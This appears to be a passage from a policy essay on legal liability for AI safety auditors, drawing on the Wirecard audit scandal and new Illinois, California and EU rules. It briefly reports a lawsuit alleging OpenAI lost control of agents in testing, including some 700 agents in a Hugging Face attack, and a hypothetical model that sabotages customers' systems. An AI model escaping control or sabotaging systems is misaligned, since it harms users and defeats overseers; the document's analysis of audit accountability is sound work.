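Wirecard was a German payments company that collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. After the *Financial Times* questioned the accounts, Wirecard hired another firm, KPMG, to investigate them. KPMG reported in April 2020.

Much of Wirecard's reported profit came from partner companies that processed payments on its behalf, mainly in Asia. The cash supposedly sat in accounts controlled by a trustee.

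| Subject | What KPMG could not verify | EY's audits |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from partners, 2016–2018 | Whether the revenue existed and, if so, whether the amounts were right | EY gave unqualified opinions on all three years |
| Cash in the trustee's accounts | Payments of about €1 billion, because it did not receive adequate bank evidence | EY did not ask the main Singapore bank for direct confirmation for three years, the *Financial Times* reported in 2020 |

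KPMG blamed the gaps on Wirecard's poor internal organisation and on the partners' unwillingness to cooperate fully. It reported that it could not tell whether the revenue was real, and it did not accuse Wirecard of inventing it. The report still showed readers that a large company could not prove where its profits came from.

Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000, barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, and fined five individual auditors. EY argued that it was the victim of an elaborate fraud involving several parties around the world. The fraud's sophistication may well explain why forged documents looked genuine, but it is a poor explanation for EY's failure to check with the bank.

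A regulator's finding does not by itself entitle investors to damages. At the time, German law capped an auditor's liability for negligence in a listed company's audit at €4 million, a tiny fraction of the losses. After the scandal, legislators raised the cap to €16 million and removed it for gross negligence.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator has sued EY in Stuttgart for about €1.5 billion. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court held that a test case brought for thousands of investors could not decide their claims against EY, a ruling that was open to appeal. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that shareholders' claims against Wirecard itself rank behind those of ordinary creditors. This left shareholders little to recover from the company and made their claims against EY more important. Neither ruling decided whether EY owed investors damages.

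The comparison between KPMG and EY is useful for AI because a developer's assurance about its logs is like the trustee's letter about Wirecard's cash. KPMG did have an easier task in one respect, because Wirecard had hired it to investigate specific allegations.

### Liability under the new AI laws

The Illinois Act punishes only developers. Under section 25, a large developer that fails to have the required audit done, breaks its own safety framework or makes a materially misleading statement about it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, and the Act does not let private individuals sue for violations.

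The Act sets no penalty for careless auditors and gives them no immunity. An audit alone does not give the developer a defence, but the developer can defend a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. A thorough audit would help the developer show this, and having refused the auditor's key request would make this harder. Section 30 preserves duties and remedies under other laws, so an injured person could still sue the developer or the auditor for ordinary negligence.

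An early version of California's SB 813 would have gone much further, giving developers a defence in injury and property-damage cases if a state-approved private body had certified their model, unless the developer had committed intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) objected that immunity weakens the incentive to take care and leaves victims to bear losses they did not cause. It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

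The enacted version has no such defence. Under section 8898.4, as GovBuddy reproduces it, an audit that follows a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. Failing to meet one of those standards does not by itself create liability. A developer can therefore present its audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the victim can point to what it left out.

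Under California's AB 1405, the state may remove an auditor from its register for breaking the rules and refer it to the Attorney General from 2029, according to the text on CalMatters. The state must first give the auditor a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates instead. AB 1405 sets no damages for people harmed by a bad audit and gives registered auditors no immunity.

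The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury from defective products without proof of negligence. It does not extend this liability to outside auditors, so a claim against an auditor would still depend on national law, as it did for TÜV.

### California's suit against OpenAI

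On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The suit relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, not on the new audit statutes. IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

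California's suit accuses OpenAI of testing without oversight, which may mean only that OpenAI failed to supervise its own tests. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office said OpenAI had used a flawed testing environment "without proper oversight". *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (AFP, 2026) quotes a similar phrase from the lawsuit, alongside a complaint about safeguards and monitoring. Neither phrase establishes that California thinks the law required an independent auditor.

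The suit names OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It also lists 100 unnamed "Does", a standard way to let the state add parties later, so it is too early to conclude that California faults no one else.

Responding to California's lawsuit, an OpenAI spokesman cited the publication of independent reports among the steps the company had taken since the attack, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The complaint alleges that about 700 agents took part, the same figure that METR published in August. A candid outside report can thus help a developer show that it cooperated, but it can also give the developer's opponent useful facts. No court has ruled on the allegations.

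### Whether liability would improve audits

The argument for making auditors liable is that it gives them a reason to look harder and to resist a friendly developer. Evidence from financial auditing gives this some support. In 1995 Congress made it harder for investors to sue auditors. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001) studied companies that went bankrupt and found that their auditors were less likely to have warned of possible failure after the law changed than before. This is what the argument predicts, though other changes in the 1990s may have contributed.

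The main objection to auditor liability is that AI auditors could not bear the risk. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, while Illinois's definition of a catastrophe includes property damage of more than $1 billion. If an auditor charged $500,000, a 1 in 2,000 chance of having to pay $1 billion would make its expected loss equal to its fee. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the developers they assess, so they have no fee to offset the risk.

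Huge liability also does little to deter an organisation that could never pay it. A nonprofit with $5 million loses everything whether the judgment is for $10 million or $1 billion. Insurance would help, but insurers don't have a long record of AI audits to base prices on, and they might exclude the most dangerous tests.

Losing small auditors is not always bad for quality. DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small accounting firms stopped auditing companies registered with the US securities regulator after rules tightened in 2002, and that the firms that left had tended to do poorer work. But many other accounting firms could take over their clients, whereas only a handful of organisations can test an advanced AI model for deception. Losing two or three of them might leave nobody to do it.

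Liability can also narrow the scope of an audit. This helps when the auditor drops a broad conclusion it cannot support, but it does harm if the auditor avoids testing for chemical weapons risks at all. The Illinois Act partly prevents such avoidance by specifying what the auditor must examine, whereas voluntary audits have no such minimum.

Unlimited liability for auditors' ordinary mistakes would probably do more harm than good while there are so few auditors. A better rule would hold auditors fully liable for statements they knew were false or had no reasonable basis to make, and cap their liability for honest mistakes at a sum they can insure. An auditor should not have to pay for leaving something unexamined if it plainly disclosed this in its report. The developer should bear most of the remaining loss because it earns the revenue from the model and controls its release.

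### What a documented refusal changes

In the Model M example, the developer refused to provide the experiments on whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. If the model later sabotaged a customer's systems and the customer sued, the written records could matter more than either party's later account of what happened.

| What the records show | Developer's position | Auditor's position |
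|---|---|---|
| The auditor asked, the developer refused, and the report disclosed this | Weaker, because it knew that a relevant check was missing | Strong, because it did not mislead readers about the gap |
| The auditor asked and the developer refused, but the report did not mention it | Still weaker, especially if it advertised the result | Much weaker, because it knew about the gap and hid it |
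| The auditor never asked | Stronger, if it would have agreed | Weaker, if a competent auditor would have asked |
| The developer supplied false records | Worst, because the customer may be able to prove fraud | Strong if it took reasonable care, weaker if it ignored warning signs |

A refusal does not prove negligence, since the developer may have had a good reason, such as protecting customers' medical records. Its position would be much better if it had written down that reason at the time and offered a substitute, such as letting the auditor run its own contained experiments.

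A developer's refusal does not end the auditor's duties. Under reasoning like that in *Schmitt*, a court could treat an unexplained refusal as a sign that something is wrong, and fault an auditor that did not follow it up. Recording the refusal only in the auditor's own files would not be enough, because the customer can rely only on what the report discloses.
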